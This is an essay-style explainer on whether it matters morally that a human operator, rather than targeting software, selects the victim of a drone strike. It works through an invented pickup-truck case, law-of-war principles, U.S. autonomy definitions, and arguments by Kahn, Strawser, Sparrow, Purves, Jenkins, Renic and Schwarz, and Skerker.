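# Remote drone strikes and algorithmic targeting: does a human operator make a moral difference?

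## How a remotely piloted strike and an algorithmic strike are decided

A remotely piloted strike is an attack from an uncrewed aircraft in which people at a distance, sometimes on another continent, select the particular target and release the weapon. The United States began making such strikes in Afghanistan in 2001, and other states, including Israel, Britain and Turkey, also make them. In an algorithmic targeting decision, software selects the particular target, using criteria that people have programmed or that it has learned from data. Navies have used a narrow form of this for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, it has spread to drones that attack ground targets.

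Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether it matters morally that a human chose the victim, if the weapon, distance and victim are the same. Answering that question requires knowing what people in a remote strike decide, which the popular picture of a lone pilot with a joystick doesn't show accurately.

### From intelligence report to missile

In an invented case, a pickup carrying four people drives towards a military checkpoint. The long objects in the back could be rifles or irrigation pipe. An armed, remotely piloted aircraft circles overhead, flown by a crew several thousand kilometres away.

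Armed forces order the steps differently and use different names for the posts, and a hurried strike can go through every step in a few minutes over the radio. Usually the process starts well before the crew sees the truck. An informant or an intercepted call has given intelligence analysts reason to expect a vehicle attack on the checkpoint. Someone then nominates the pickup, proposing it to a headquarters as a target and giving the grounds. The nomination here rests on a description of the pickup and its route, whereas one for a strike planned in advance may rest on weeks of work on one named person.

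During the next stage, observation, the pilot flies the aircraft, a sensor operator works the camera and targeting laser, and analysts elsewhere watch the same video and share their interpretation. They count the people, look for children and try to tell whether any long objects are weapons.

A legal adviser tells the commander whether a strike would be lawful on the facts as they appear. The advice turns largely on three duties in the law of war:

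- Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians as such. (Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting.)
- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If two of the four passengers are children, this is the rule that bites.
- Precautions are the feasible steps to verify a target, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that proves unlawful, such as waiting another minute for a better view of the pipes.

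A commander with the necessary authority, not the adviser, decides whether to approve the strike, refuse it or ask for more observation. The pilot releases the missile only after getting approval and checking that the truck on the screen is still the one the commander meant. If the missile is laser-guided, the sensor operator can sometimes still steer it into empty ground while it is in the air.

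Everyone in this chain also works under rules of engagement, the orders on when and against whom a force may use its weapons. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Beldon, 2015), a prize essay by a Royal Air Force officer, reports the British defence ministry's position that these rules are the same for remotely piloted and traditional aircraft, and that a trained person controls the Reaper drone at all times. Controlling the aircraft doesn't make the pilot the one who decided on the strike. The pilot has a last look and can refuse, but other people supplied the intelligence, proposed the truck as a target and approved its destruction.

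Military doctrine describes this division with the terms command and control. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Australian version, which defines command as responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, and control as a narrower authority concerned with carrying out orders. The officer who approves the strike on the pickup exercises command, and the crew's work is closer to control. "Taking the human out" can mean several things, because software could take over the crew's work, or the analysts', and leave a commander in place.

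### Four ways to divide the work

An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves approval to a person. An autonomous weapon goes further and attacks what it has selected. It does so by matching sensor data against a target profile, a set of features such as heat, shape, speed or movement that marks something as a target. Applied to the pickup, the possibilities look like this:

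| Arrangement | Who selects the pickup | When, and with what information | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew selects and fires | The crew and the headquarters behind it | During the watch, from live video, radio and intelligence reports | Hold fire, or sometimes divert the missile |
| Software proposes, a person approves | Software marks the truck; a person accepts or rejects it | Before release, from the software's output and whatever else there is time to check | Reject the proposal or ask for more observation |
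| A weapon selects and fires, a person can stop it | The weapon's software | After activation, from sensor data matched to a profile; the supervisor has a display | Override, if there is time |
| A weapon selects and fires alone | The weapon's software | After activation, from sensor data; the commander chose the profile, area and hours beforehand | Nothing, unless the design allows a recall |

The boundaries are less sharp than the table makes them look, and approval is one example. The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only what an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize selected targets and even time the shot, provided the operator keeps the decision to select. Software can therefore do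 nearly all the searching without changing the weapon's category. Hepworth and colleagues point out that software can shape a decision without recommending anything, by assembling the picture a commander looks at, though they add that any piece of information can do the same. That's fair, but a ranked list of targets seems to merit more suspicion than a map, since it gives the person a ready answer to accept or reject.

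It is similarly hard to say when a weapon counts as supervised. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, uses the example of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in an area but that a commander can switch off. The entry treats the difference between supervised and unsupervised systems as generally one of degree, and notes that humans react far more slowly than defensive systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome. How much an override helps depends on how much time and information the supervisor has. If the supervisor of the pickup strike has only two seconds and a flashing icon, the truck's passengers are hardly better off than they would be with no supervisor.

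With an unsupervised weapon, the human decision comes early and is general. According to Anews, the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. This capability existed by the early 1990s in the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar emitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

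Whether a person decides on each strike depends as much on orders as on the drone's design. Just Security also describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But an operator makes the final decision on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. A change of instructions alone could move the same aircraft to another row of the table.

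Many writers call these arrangements "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal classifications. Usage is also inconsistent, as *Warfare* equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous systems, whereas Just Security matches semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop". Stating who selects the target is safer than using these terms.

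### What it means to select a target

The two most widely used definitions of an autonomous weapon both depend on the verb "select." The International Committee of the Red Cross, as Outlook India reports its position, defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. The U.S. Department of Defense defines them as weapon systems that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. Its definition expressly includes supervised weapons, which an operator can override.

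Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Department dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised its 2012 directive. The change makes little difference, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. The wording may change again, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. No reliable report of a new text had appeared by early December 2026, so this section uses the January 2023 definitions.

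The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials often describe this as requiring a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says there is no such requirement. The directive also requires most autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects, but not if they would select people as targets.

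Some definitions of "autonomous" are much stricter than the American one. Beldon reserves the term for systems that can interpret higher-level intent and analyse their own context, and classes Phalanx as merely automated. No weapon met that standard in 2015, though Phalanx already met the American one. A government's assurance that it has no autonomous weapons therefore means little unless we know which definition it uses.

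The American glossary also makes a distinction that matters more for the moral question. An operator can select an individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Someone who orders an attack on one particular pickup has chosen an individual target, while someone who orders an attack on any pickup with three or more occupants that approaches the checkpoint at speed has chosen a class and left the weapon to find its members.

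During an attack, it can become unclear whether the commander or the weapon selected the target. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether drones that then hunt for single tanks supposedly from that formation are still attacking what the commander selected.

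A strike can target a known individual or anyone who fits a profile, whether people or software identify the target. In what became known as signature strikes, American crews attacked people whose names they did not know because their behaviour fitted a pattern. A commander can also select one known man and use face recognition to find him. A human crew can set the profile aside when something about a particular truck doesn't fit, but whether crews do so in practice is an empirical question.

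### Written rules and trained classifiers

Programmers can write a target profile by hand. Beldon quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey's remark that systems like Phalanx reduce to "the humble IF/THEN statement". For the pickup, the rule might be that if a vehicle is a pickup, carries at least three people, is within 500 metres of the checkpoint, and is moving faster than 40 kilometres an hour, then the system treats it as a target. The rule may be terrible, since a family hurrying to a wedding could satisfy it, but anyone can read it beforehand and object.

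A trained classifier instead learns its criterion from examples. Developers collect many images, label them as hostile or harmless, and let a program adjust its internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. For a new image *x*, the classifier computes a score *s(x)*, say between 0 and 1, and the system treats the object as a target if *s(x)* is at least some threshold *t*. People choose the examples, the labels and *t*, but nobody writes down the criterion itself, and it may be hard to work out afterwards. For example, the classifier may have picked up on a roof rack that happened to be common among the hostile examples.

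Choosing *t* means accepting a rate of error in advance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pickup in a hundred on this road carries attackers, and that at the chosen threshold the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 pickups, it flags 9 with attackers and about 50 without, so roughly five in six of the flagged trucks are harmless. A crew with the same error rates would do no better, but it would make its errors one truck at a time, whereas whoever sets the threshold decides about all the trucks before any of them appears.

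### The same pickup, assessed twice

A matched comparison uses two strikes that differ only in who or what selects the target. In both, the pickup approaches the checkpoint with the same four occupants, and the people who launched the mission are the same distance away. In the first strike, a crew watches the video, concludes that the passengers are attackers and fires a missile. In the second, software receives the same video, classifies the truck as matching its target profile and releases the same missile from the same aircraft, with no person approving the choice.

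Real strikes almost never come in such pairs. An autonomous weapon may be cheaper than a Reaper, less accurate, or used against a different kind of enemy, and any of these differences could explain why one strike seems worse than another. Matching the strikes removes these differences. For example, if killing from a safe distance is wrong, it is equally wrong in both versions of the pickup strike, so it can't be a reason to prefer the crew.

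The two strikes should match in risk as well as in result. If the software was much more likely than the human operator to mistake pipes for rifles, its strike was more reckless even if it happened to be right. The comparison therefore assumes equal chances of misidentification and covers two cases, one with four attackers in the truck and one with four farm workers.

Consequentialist reasoning judges acts by their outcomes. Since the two strikes have the same outcomes and risks, it gives no reason to prefer either one when they are considered in isolation. Deontological reasoning holds that some duties and rights bind us whatever the outcome. On that view the strikes might still differ, perhaps because the victims were owed a decision by someone able to understand what killing them meant. An objection of this kind would hold even if algorithmic targeting produced the best results available.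 The matched pair is the right test of the objection because accident rates are the same in both cases and so can't support it.

This comparison is simple, but it covers only one truck. A crew watches one road at a time, while copies of the same software could watch a thousand, and a fault in that software would recur in every copy. For that reason, a consequentialist who sees no difference between the two pickup strikes can still oppose algorithmic targeting as a policy. Similarly, someone who thinks the crew's decision has a value of its own can conclude that saving enough lives would outweigh that value.

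## Moral objections that apply to both kinds of strike

Critics raised many of the familiar objections to autonomous weapons years earlier against remotely piloted aircraft, and some of them before that against bombers and artillery. An objection marks a moral difference between the two pickup strikes only if it counts more heavily against the algorithm than against the remote pilot. Some objections apply to both but weigh more heavily against the algorithm because software works faster and on a larger scale. An objection that applies equally to both may still be correct, but it is a reason to restrict both kinds of strike rather than to prefer the remote pilot.

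### Killing without risk

In 2002 the legal scholar Paul Kahn described what he called the paradox of riskless warfare. Soldiers may ordinarily kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong as individuals, including conscripts. Kahn explains that this is because each side endangers the other, so everyone acts in something like self-defence. On his account, an army that can kill without any danger to itself loses that justification. As Simpson (2015) restates the argument, when a weak enemy poses no threat to a superpower, the superpower's soldiers must treat their opponents roughly as police would. Police need grounds for shooting someone that concern him in particular, such as an attack he is about to carry out, and belonging to the other side isn't enough.

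The philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser reached nearly the opposite conclusion in "Moral Predators" (2010). He argued that a military fighting justly has a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft. His reasoning, which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes at length, goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who orders another person to achieve a good goal should, other things being equal, avoid exposing that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer means could. The chosen means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Strawser calls this the principle of unnecessary risk.
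2. Remotely piloted aircraft protect the pilot without interfering with the pilot's ability to act justly.
3. So a military engaged in a justified action must use them in place of crewed aircraft, provided it loses no significant capability by doing so.

Moral judgments about these strikes depend heavily on whether their purpose is justified. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) points out that one-sided killing troubles us less if it stops ethnic cleansing, and that the duty to protect soldiers seems less compelling if their orders serve an unjust objective.

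Kahn and Strawser disagree about where the permission to kill comes from. Kahn thinks it comes from mutual danger, whatever the soldiers are fighting for. A blog post, *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), reports Strawser's view that the permission depends on the cause, and that someone fighting for a just cause has no duty to an unjust enemy to share the risk. Strawser's view seems more convincing in the pickup case with four attackers. The attackers are about to kill soldiers at the checkpoint, and the crew may defend those soldiers from a safe distance, just as a police sniper may shoot a hostage-taker who can't reach him.

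Kahn's argument is stronger when nobody nearby needs protection. Similarly, in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, Enemark finds a drone strike easier to justify when it saves people from immediate attack than when it targets someone who might pose a threat at some unspecified time.

The objection that the attacking side faces little risk applies to both remotely piloted and algorithmic strikes. A pilot on another continent is already out of physical danger, so replacing the pilot with software hardly reduces that side's risk. The objection also applies well beyond drones. Olsthoorn's example is the 1999 Kosovo war, which killed about 500 civilians and nobody on NATO's side.

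In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer demands that soldiers accept some danger to themselves if this would spare civilians. Neither kind of strike can meet this demand. Olsthoorn doubts that they should have to, since an uncrewed aircraft can fly lower and slower than a crewed one and may give a better view of who is on the ground. Sending a pilot instead "just to prove your valor" could then put the local population at greater risk.

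Strawser did not extend his duty to autonomous weapons. According to the review of his paper, he saw no proof that remote aircraft must lead to them, and he recommended banning their development. He also argued that strong enough reasons can override the principle of unnecessary risk, and that the principled objections to autonomy do. He therefore thinks the two pickup strikes differ, but the difference has to come from those objections rather than from risk.

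In the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen extends Strawser's principle from lethal risk to psychological and moral risk, meaning trauma and the burden of being to blame. He argues that if an autonomous weapon obeys the laws of war as well as human-controlled systems do on average, a state should use it to spare its own people these harms. This argument does distinguish between the two kinds of strike, and it favours the algorithmic one.

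Riesen supports the part about blame with a thought experiment. Three wanted men are in a house with three civilians, and either one commander or a panel of eleven decides whether to bomb it. The commander and the panel are equally likely to decide correctly. Riesen prefers the panel because he thinks a little blame for many people is less bad than a lot of blame for one, just as mild pain for a hundred people is less bad than agony for one.

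But the three civilians gain nothing from this arrangement. Someone who expects to carry the blame may also check the house more carefully before deciding. Riesen accepts that sharing out responsibility could make a drone pilot less careful, but replies that it can't affect how a machine behaves. That is true, but it may still affect how carefully people choose the machine's target profile and decide where to send it.

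### Distance and the missing encounter

The distance is the same in both pickup strikes, but it often disturbs people because the killer never meets the victim. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who treated Vietnam veterans, wrote of "numbed" warfare, in which the enemy becomes a blip on a screen and the fighter has no relationship with him.

This describes some bomber crews better than it describes drone crews. Olsthoorn cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper teams. Lee thinks the crew of a fast jet passing low over an enemy may be less emotionally involved than a Reaper crew, and drone crews can suffer lasting distress. Drone crews do encounter their victims, but the encounter is one-way because the people in the pickup don't know anyone is watching.

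Such an encounter can lead to mercy. In the First World War, the writer Robert Graves chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. The law didn't require him to hold back. The political scientist Yvonne Chiu thinks soldiers like Graves make a category mistake, because war was never meant to give both sides an equal chance. A Reaper crew could make the same choice as Graves, but software would do so only if its rules or training happened to rule out that kind of target.

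Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, objected that the targets of autonomous weapons have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". The farm workers in the pickup have little chance to appeal to the drone crew either. But someone watching might see a child climb down from the truck and decide to wait, so the objection counts more against the algorithm. Still, a gunner who shells a map coordinate gives the people there no such chance, and few of us think artillery is wrong for that reason. If the lack of a human encounter matters, it is probably because victims are owed a judgement about their own case, which is a separate claim from the one about distance.

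In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) organises the ethics of armed drones around four concepts, which help describe what changes as agency passes from people to machines. Two of them, warfare and violent law enforcement, concern the purpose of the killing. The other two concern how people take part in it: "tele-intimate" violence, in which a distant operator watches the victim closely, and "devolved" violence, which humans hand over to artificial intelligence. Enemark thinks debaters often talk past each other because they have different concepts in mind.

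Human operators can hand control to software one function at a time. A satellite link can delay signals by several seconds, which is a practical reason to let software take over navigation or mid-air refuelling. On Enemark's scheme, handing over control of the weapon moves the strike under a different moral concept, though an engineer may see it as one more step of the same kind.

Enemark's opening example is the American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and nine others near Baghdad in January 2020. The US government described the strike both as preventing an attack and as delivering justice, and Enemark notes that it remains unclear what kind of violence the operators thought they were committing. If software had picked out Soleimani's car instead, it would be just as unclear whether the killing was war, policing or punishment, so an objection to that ambiguity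 applies to both kinds of strike. But there would be no operator whose understanding we could ask about, only the officials who authorised the strike and whoever set up the software.

### Killing by category

People chose whom to kill by category long before they used software to do it. In signature strikes on unnamed people, officials decide which behaviour counts as hostile, analysts compare what they see with those criteria, and a commander approves the attack. In principle, the criteria are a target profile that people apply by hand.

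Targeting people for their behaviour is sometimes justified. A man aiming a rocket at a checkpoint fits a pattern too, and nobody needs to know his name before stopping him. The problem is with patterns that are only correlated with being an enemy, such as driving a certain road with other young men. If Kahn is right that riskless killing must meet a police standard, such patterns fall short of it whether a person or a program applies them.

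Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), argue that autonomous weapons make killing systematic in a way that erodes restraint. They object to violence dominated by classification, calculation and optimisation, though not to all military organisation, and they think such violence does two kinds of damage.

The first is to the people targeted. A fixed category hides the differences between individuals, including the ones that would show that someone isn't a legitimate target, and gives the person no way to contest the label. The second is to those who do the killing. Here Renic and Schwarz borrow three processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman:

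- Authorization: people feel less responsible for violence that an authority has approved. With autonomous weapons, the apparent superiority of the machine can play the part of the authority.
- Routinization: the work becomes a series of procedures, with fewer moments at which anyone has to ask whether it is right.
- Dehumanization: victims lose their standing as people, and those who kill them come to act as parts of a system.

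Their evidence is historical, though they say they aren't equating autonomous weapons with genocide. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by body count, and soldiers could treat anyone in loose black clothing as a potential enemy. In the American drone programme, officials first justified strikes as aimed at confirmed, high-level terrorists, but the standard slipped as killing became routine. An intelligence source said that a target became just a "selector" to an analyst, and that people tracking him eventually stopped using his name. This happened even to people whose identities were known.

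People did the killing in all these examples, and Renic and Schwarz admit that the problem isn't specific to any one technology. The history is good evidence that systematic killing weakens restraint, but much weaker evidence that keeping a human operator prevents this, since people were involved at every stage in Vietnam. Most of Renic and Schwarz's argument applies to a human-run target list, and nearly all of it applies to a crew that mechanically uses a behavioural checklist to judge the pickup.

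Some defenders of autonomous weapons would go further and deny that the machine adds anything. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller writes that such weapons "simply execute the targeting rules that humans have programmed into them". On this view, an algorithmic strike is a signature strike with a delay between the decision and the attack. Renic and Schwarz reply that developers train these systems rather than merely program them. Their reply seems right for a learned classifier, where nobody wrote down the category that the victim fell into. Heller's description works better for a hand-written rule.

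Renic and Schwarz also claim a difference in kind, because autonomous weapons lack the capacity for restraint, while people in human-run systems have it but constantly fail to use it. Their claim depends on how much that capacity is worth when people rarely use it, which the history of systematic killing can't settle.

The difference in degree is easier to defend. Autonomous weapons can cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it from minutes to seconds. A slower chain of analysts and commanders gives someone time to say that the supposed rifles look like pipes, although people often fail to use it. An attack within seconds removes that opportunity. Every copy of the software also repeats the same mistakes.

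### Easier resort to force

A government that risks none of its own soldiers may fight more often. Lefante (2023) raises this worry about remotely piloted aircraft, which may lower resistance to using force because they keep the operator safe. Andresen (2016), in *Putting Lethal Force on the Table*, argues that drones change which options governments consider, and so put more civilian lives at risk. In Pakistan or Yemen, the realistic alternative to a drone strike was often no attack at all, rather than a bombing raid that might have killed more bystanders. Barack Obama said of his own drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms.

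He was describing strikes that people selected and approved. Strawser answers the worry by arguing that any military advantage makes war more tempting, so remote aircraft are not unusual in this respect. Riesen says the same of autonomous weapons, and adds that nobody should assume without evidence that they will lower the threshold for using force more than earlier technologies did. He's right that this is an empirical question, but the answer could differ between the decision to start a war and the decision to carry out one more strike.

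Taking the pilot out of danger probably did more to make wars easier to start than taking the remote crew out of the decision would, because voters notice casualties and the second step saves few further lives on the attacker's side. But each remotely piloted strike still takes up the time of a crew, analysts and a commander, all of whom are limited in number. It also needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam, whereas a fully autonomous weapon can carry on without one.

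Nobody designed these limits as moral safeguards, but they restrict how often and where a government can strike. Without them, a government that is no more willing to start a war than before might still attack many more pickups in a war it is already fighting.

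## Whether a killing needs a person who judges the individual case

Relatives of the people in the pickup might complain that no person decided on these particular deaths. A remote crew would be just as safe and far away, so their complaint must be that a crew does something in selecting the truck that software can't.

Philosophers have proposed four things that may be missing when no person judges the individual case: the killer's reasoning, the relation between killer and victim, the permission to kill, and the freedom not to kill. Their arguments are all deontological, but they lead to different conclusions about whether it is enough for a person merely to approve a target that software proposes.

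### Judgement that doesn't fit into rules

In 2015 Strawser, the defender of remotely piloted aircraft, set out two objections to autonomous weapons with the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a blog essay critical of their paper, puts the first objection in three steps:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
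2. Moral judgement can't be codified.
3. So an autonomous weapon can't exercise moral judgement.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser add a premise from just war theory, that those who fight must be able to appreciate moral reasons and act on them. It follows that software shouldn't decide whom to kill.

They spend most of their effort on the second step. They rely partly on John McDowell, who thought that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtly it was written, would strike us as wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement uses general principles at all.

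Suppose the software is programmed to attack any truck carrying three or more armed people towards the checkpoint. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that men in many conflict zones carry weapons as a matter of honour. The programmers might therefore add an exception for rifles slung over the shoulder. But the passengers in the next truck might be holding their rifles because there are bandits on the road. A thoughtful observer might recognise this without a rule, whereas the programmers would need to add another exception.

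The argument fails as stated because its first step is weak. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that machine learning may get around this step by letting a system infer its own moral principles. Language models can now discuss a case like the pickup in moral terms, though nobody gave them an exhaustive list of principles.

Its conclusion might still be true. A classifier that has learned to associate roof racks with attackers doesn't follow written rules either, and nobody would credit it with moral judgement. Purves and his co-authors leave open whether judgement requires consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions to fit each other. They think no computer can have whatever it requires, and that if they are right, this holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". Philosophical Disquisitions treats such claims with caution, because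 predictions about what artificial intelligence can never do tend to turn out wrong.

On this argument, a person who approves the software's proposal supplies the missing judgement only if they consider the particular truck. Someone who only checks that the truck meets the criteria is applying a code, just as the software does.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection grants that software might behave as well as a good soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish three kinds of mistake. Taking irrigation pipe for rifles is an empirical mistake, and firing a moment too late is a practical one. A moral mistake is a failure to weigh the facts properly, such as accepting the deaths of two children in order to kill one minor fighter. Software may well make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than people do. But the philosophers think something would still be wrong:

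1. Someone who kills in war should do so for the reasons that justify the killing.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Software has no such states.
4. So software can't kill for the right reasons, even when it kills a legitimate target.

They support the first premise with two imaginary soldiers. One is a racist who enlists to kill people of a certain ethnicity but attacks only legitimate targets. The other is a sociopath who obeys every rule and feels nothing about the people he kills. Many of us would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath.

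Two of the three philosophers later conceded much of this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins admit that the objection "cuts both ways", because software that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. It doesn't hate the people in the truck or want to avenge a friend. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern with motives is a reason to replace them with software.

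The objection also leaves unclear whose reasons count. In a remotely piloted strike, the pilot may fire mainly because the commander approved it. If a commander's good reasons are enough, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to protect the checkpoint has them too. The objection distinguishes the two strikes only if it requires someone to have a reason to kill these particular people.

A person who approves the software's proposal could have such a reason. But if the approver's only reason is that the software marked the truck, they would have had the same reason whether it carried attackers or farm workers. Commanders also rely on what analysts tell them, but an analyst has her own reasons, and the commander can ask her for them.

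Purves, Jenkins and Strawser allow that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection that a machine lacks reasons. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. In the matched pickup strikes, the error rates are equal, so nothing outweighs the objection and the crew should make the decision.

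### Cars and landmines

Many people who are horrified by autonomous weapons look forward to driverless cars, which looks like a double standard, since a driverless car may also have to "choose" whom to hit when its brakes fail. Philosophical Disquisitions reports that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser criticised earlier objections to autonomous weapons for applying just as easily to driverless cars. Their own first argument seems open to the same criticism, since moral judgement is no easier to codify for a car than for a weapon.

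The best answer is probably that a weapon kills someone because it has selected that person, whereas a car kills by accident. This justifies treating the two differently, but it assumes that targeting people is special in some way, which neither the argument about rules nor the one about reasons explains.

Landmines are a more awkward comparison. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A mine that recognised children and stayed inert would save lives, but it would also be selecting its victims without moral reasons, so the second argument gives an objection to it that doesn't apply to the ordinary mine. Purves and his co-authors accept this and reply that the lives saved can count for more. On their view, something is still lost when a mine can tell a child from a soldier, even if the change is worth making, though it's hard to see what loss the child's parents would recognise.

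### Weapons with moral reasoning built in

Some researchers want to give weapons the moral reasoning that critics say they lack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would build ethical constraints into the weapon. Arkin doesn't think it has to be perfect, only better than human soldiers. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* defends that standard on the grounds that soldiers commit war crimes "with frightening frequency".

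MacIntosh (2017) goes further, concluding that we should automate the making, administration and enforcement of law as much as possible. He argues that law and morality resemble automata in some of their structure, and that designers can leave out human biases.

Sparrow thinks the governor oversimplifies ethics by treating it as a set of clear rules, clearly ranked for when they conflict. He argues that telling whether a killing is murder requires applying concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice, and that even a rule that sorted every killing correctly wouldn't capture why murder is a great evil. The first objection seems weaker against a trained system than against one with hand-written constraints. The second applies to both, but it matters only if a killer needs to understand why murder is evil as well as avoid committing it.

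Another proposal is for the weapon to alert a person when its programming can't resolve a case. Sparrow objects that recognising a case as morally difficult takes the same kind of judgement as resolving it. If the software classifies the farm workers as attackers with high confidence, it won't alert anyone. The same problem arises when a person approves targets but sees only the cases that the software refers to her.

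Some philosophers think military robots should interpret human expressions of blame and respond to them. That might improve the next strike, but it wouldn't help the people in this truck, because the blame would come after the strike that hit them.

### A relation between killer and victim

Sparrow looks for the missing element between the killer and the victim. He starts from Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972), which argues that we must treat even our enemies as persons:

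1. Whatever we intentionally do to another person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject".
2. An attack can meet this condition only if someone stands in a relation to the target as one person to another, and acknowledges the facts that make him a legitimate target or protect him.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody stands in that relation.
4. So the attack fails to respect the target's humanity.

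The crew's relation to the people in the pickup is brief and one-sided. But when the crew asks whether those people might be civilians, it acknowledges that they could have a right not to be attacked. If the software selects the pickup, in Sparrow's view nobody decides, in some fundamental sense, whether the people in it should live or die.

Sparrow himself raises the main reply, which is that the weapon may be just a tool, and the officer who launches it is the one who kills. This officer doesn't know whom the weapon will kill, but neither does a missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away. When someone lays a mine, it isn't even settled yet who the victim will be. If these people can stand in the right relation to those they kill, it isn't clear why the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can't.

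Sparrow accepts part of this. He suspects that a machine making complex choices may have enough agency, or something close to it, to interfere with the officer's intention. But he admits that some weapons now being designed will probably have no agency at all. MacIntosh would dispute even the first point, because he thinks deploying a robot is ethically much like deploying a soldier, whom we don't directly control either. That doesn't quite answer Sparrow, since a soldier, unlike a robot, can acknowledge the enemy's humanity.

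Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow may have misread Nagel, who was more concerned with the victim than with the killer. On their reading, an attack respects someone if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, rather than to his ethnicity or where he is. A weapon that discriminates well enough could do that. The four attackers would then have no complaint against the software, and the four farm workers would have the same complaint against the software as against the crew.

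Sparrow has a second argument that applies if the weapon is only a tool. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared social understandings. Similarly, Sparrow thinks most people already regard sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin, and he cites a survey that found strong public hostility to using robots this way. The officer would then be relating to the people in the truck, but disrespectfully.

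Sparrow considers this enough to justify a treaty banning autonomous weapons, though he grants that the case is much weaker than critics might prefer. The case would also fail if people became used to such weapons, because using them would then no longer express contempt, even though nothing about the weapons or their victims had changed.

A person who approves each target can restore the relation in Sparrow's first argument by considering the people in the truck. If the weapon is only a tool, the relation already exists without her. Under the second argument, whether her approval matters depends entirely on how society sees her role, and people who dislike the thought of a robot killing someone may dislike it almost as much when a person approves the strike with a hurried click.

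### Who received the permission to kill

Skerker and colleagues begin by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. They rely on the doctrine of the moral equality of combatants, which holds that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to fight, whichever side is in the right, as long as they follow the rules.

Their explanation relies on claim-rights and liberty-rights. A claim-right is a right that others not treat you in a certain way. If you cede it to someone, that person gains a liberty-right, a permission to do what would otherwise wrong you. For example, foreign police don't wrong a tourist by making her obey lawful orders, because her duty to support just institutions extends to institutions abroad. Similarly, a soldier cedes to enemy soldiers the right not to be targeted, and gains permission to target them.

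None of this requires anyone to sign anything. It is a model of what someone takes on by becoming a soldier. Nor does the soldier give up the right to life altogether, which would allow anyone at all to kill him. The argument against autonomous weapons then goes like this:

1. Soldiers cede the right not to be targeted only to agents who can have duties.
2. To have duties, an agent must appreciate the value of human life.
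3. Software can't appreciate it.
4. So software has no permission to target soldiers.
5. A commander's own permission doesn't include handing the targeting over to something that could never receive such a permission.
6. So a commander who uses an autonomous weapon against soldiers wrongs them.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base the third premise on the view that we come to value other people's lives by recognising in others what we know from our own case, above all that we will die and that our projects matter to us. Software has no such experience to draw on, so they place it below the sociopath, who at least knows that his own life matters to him.

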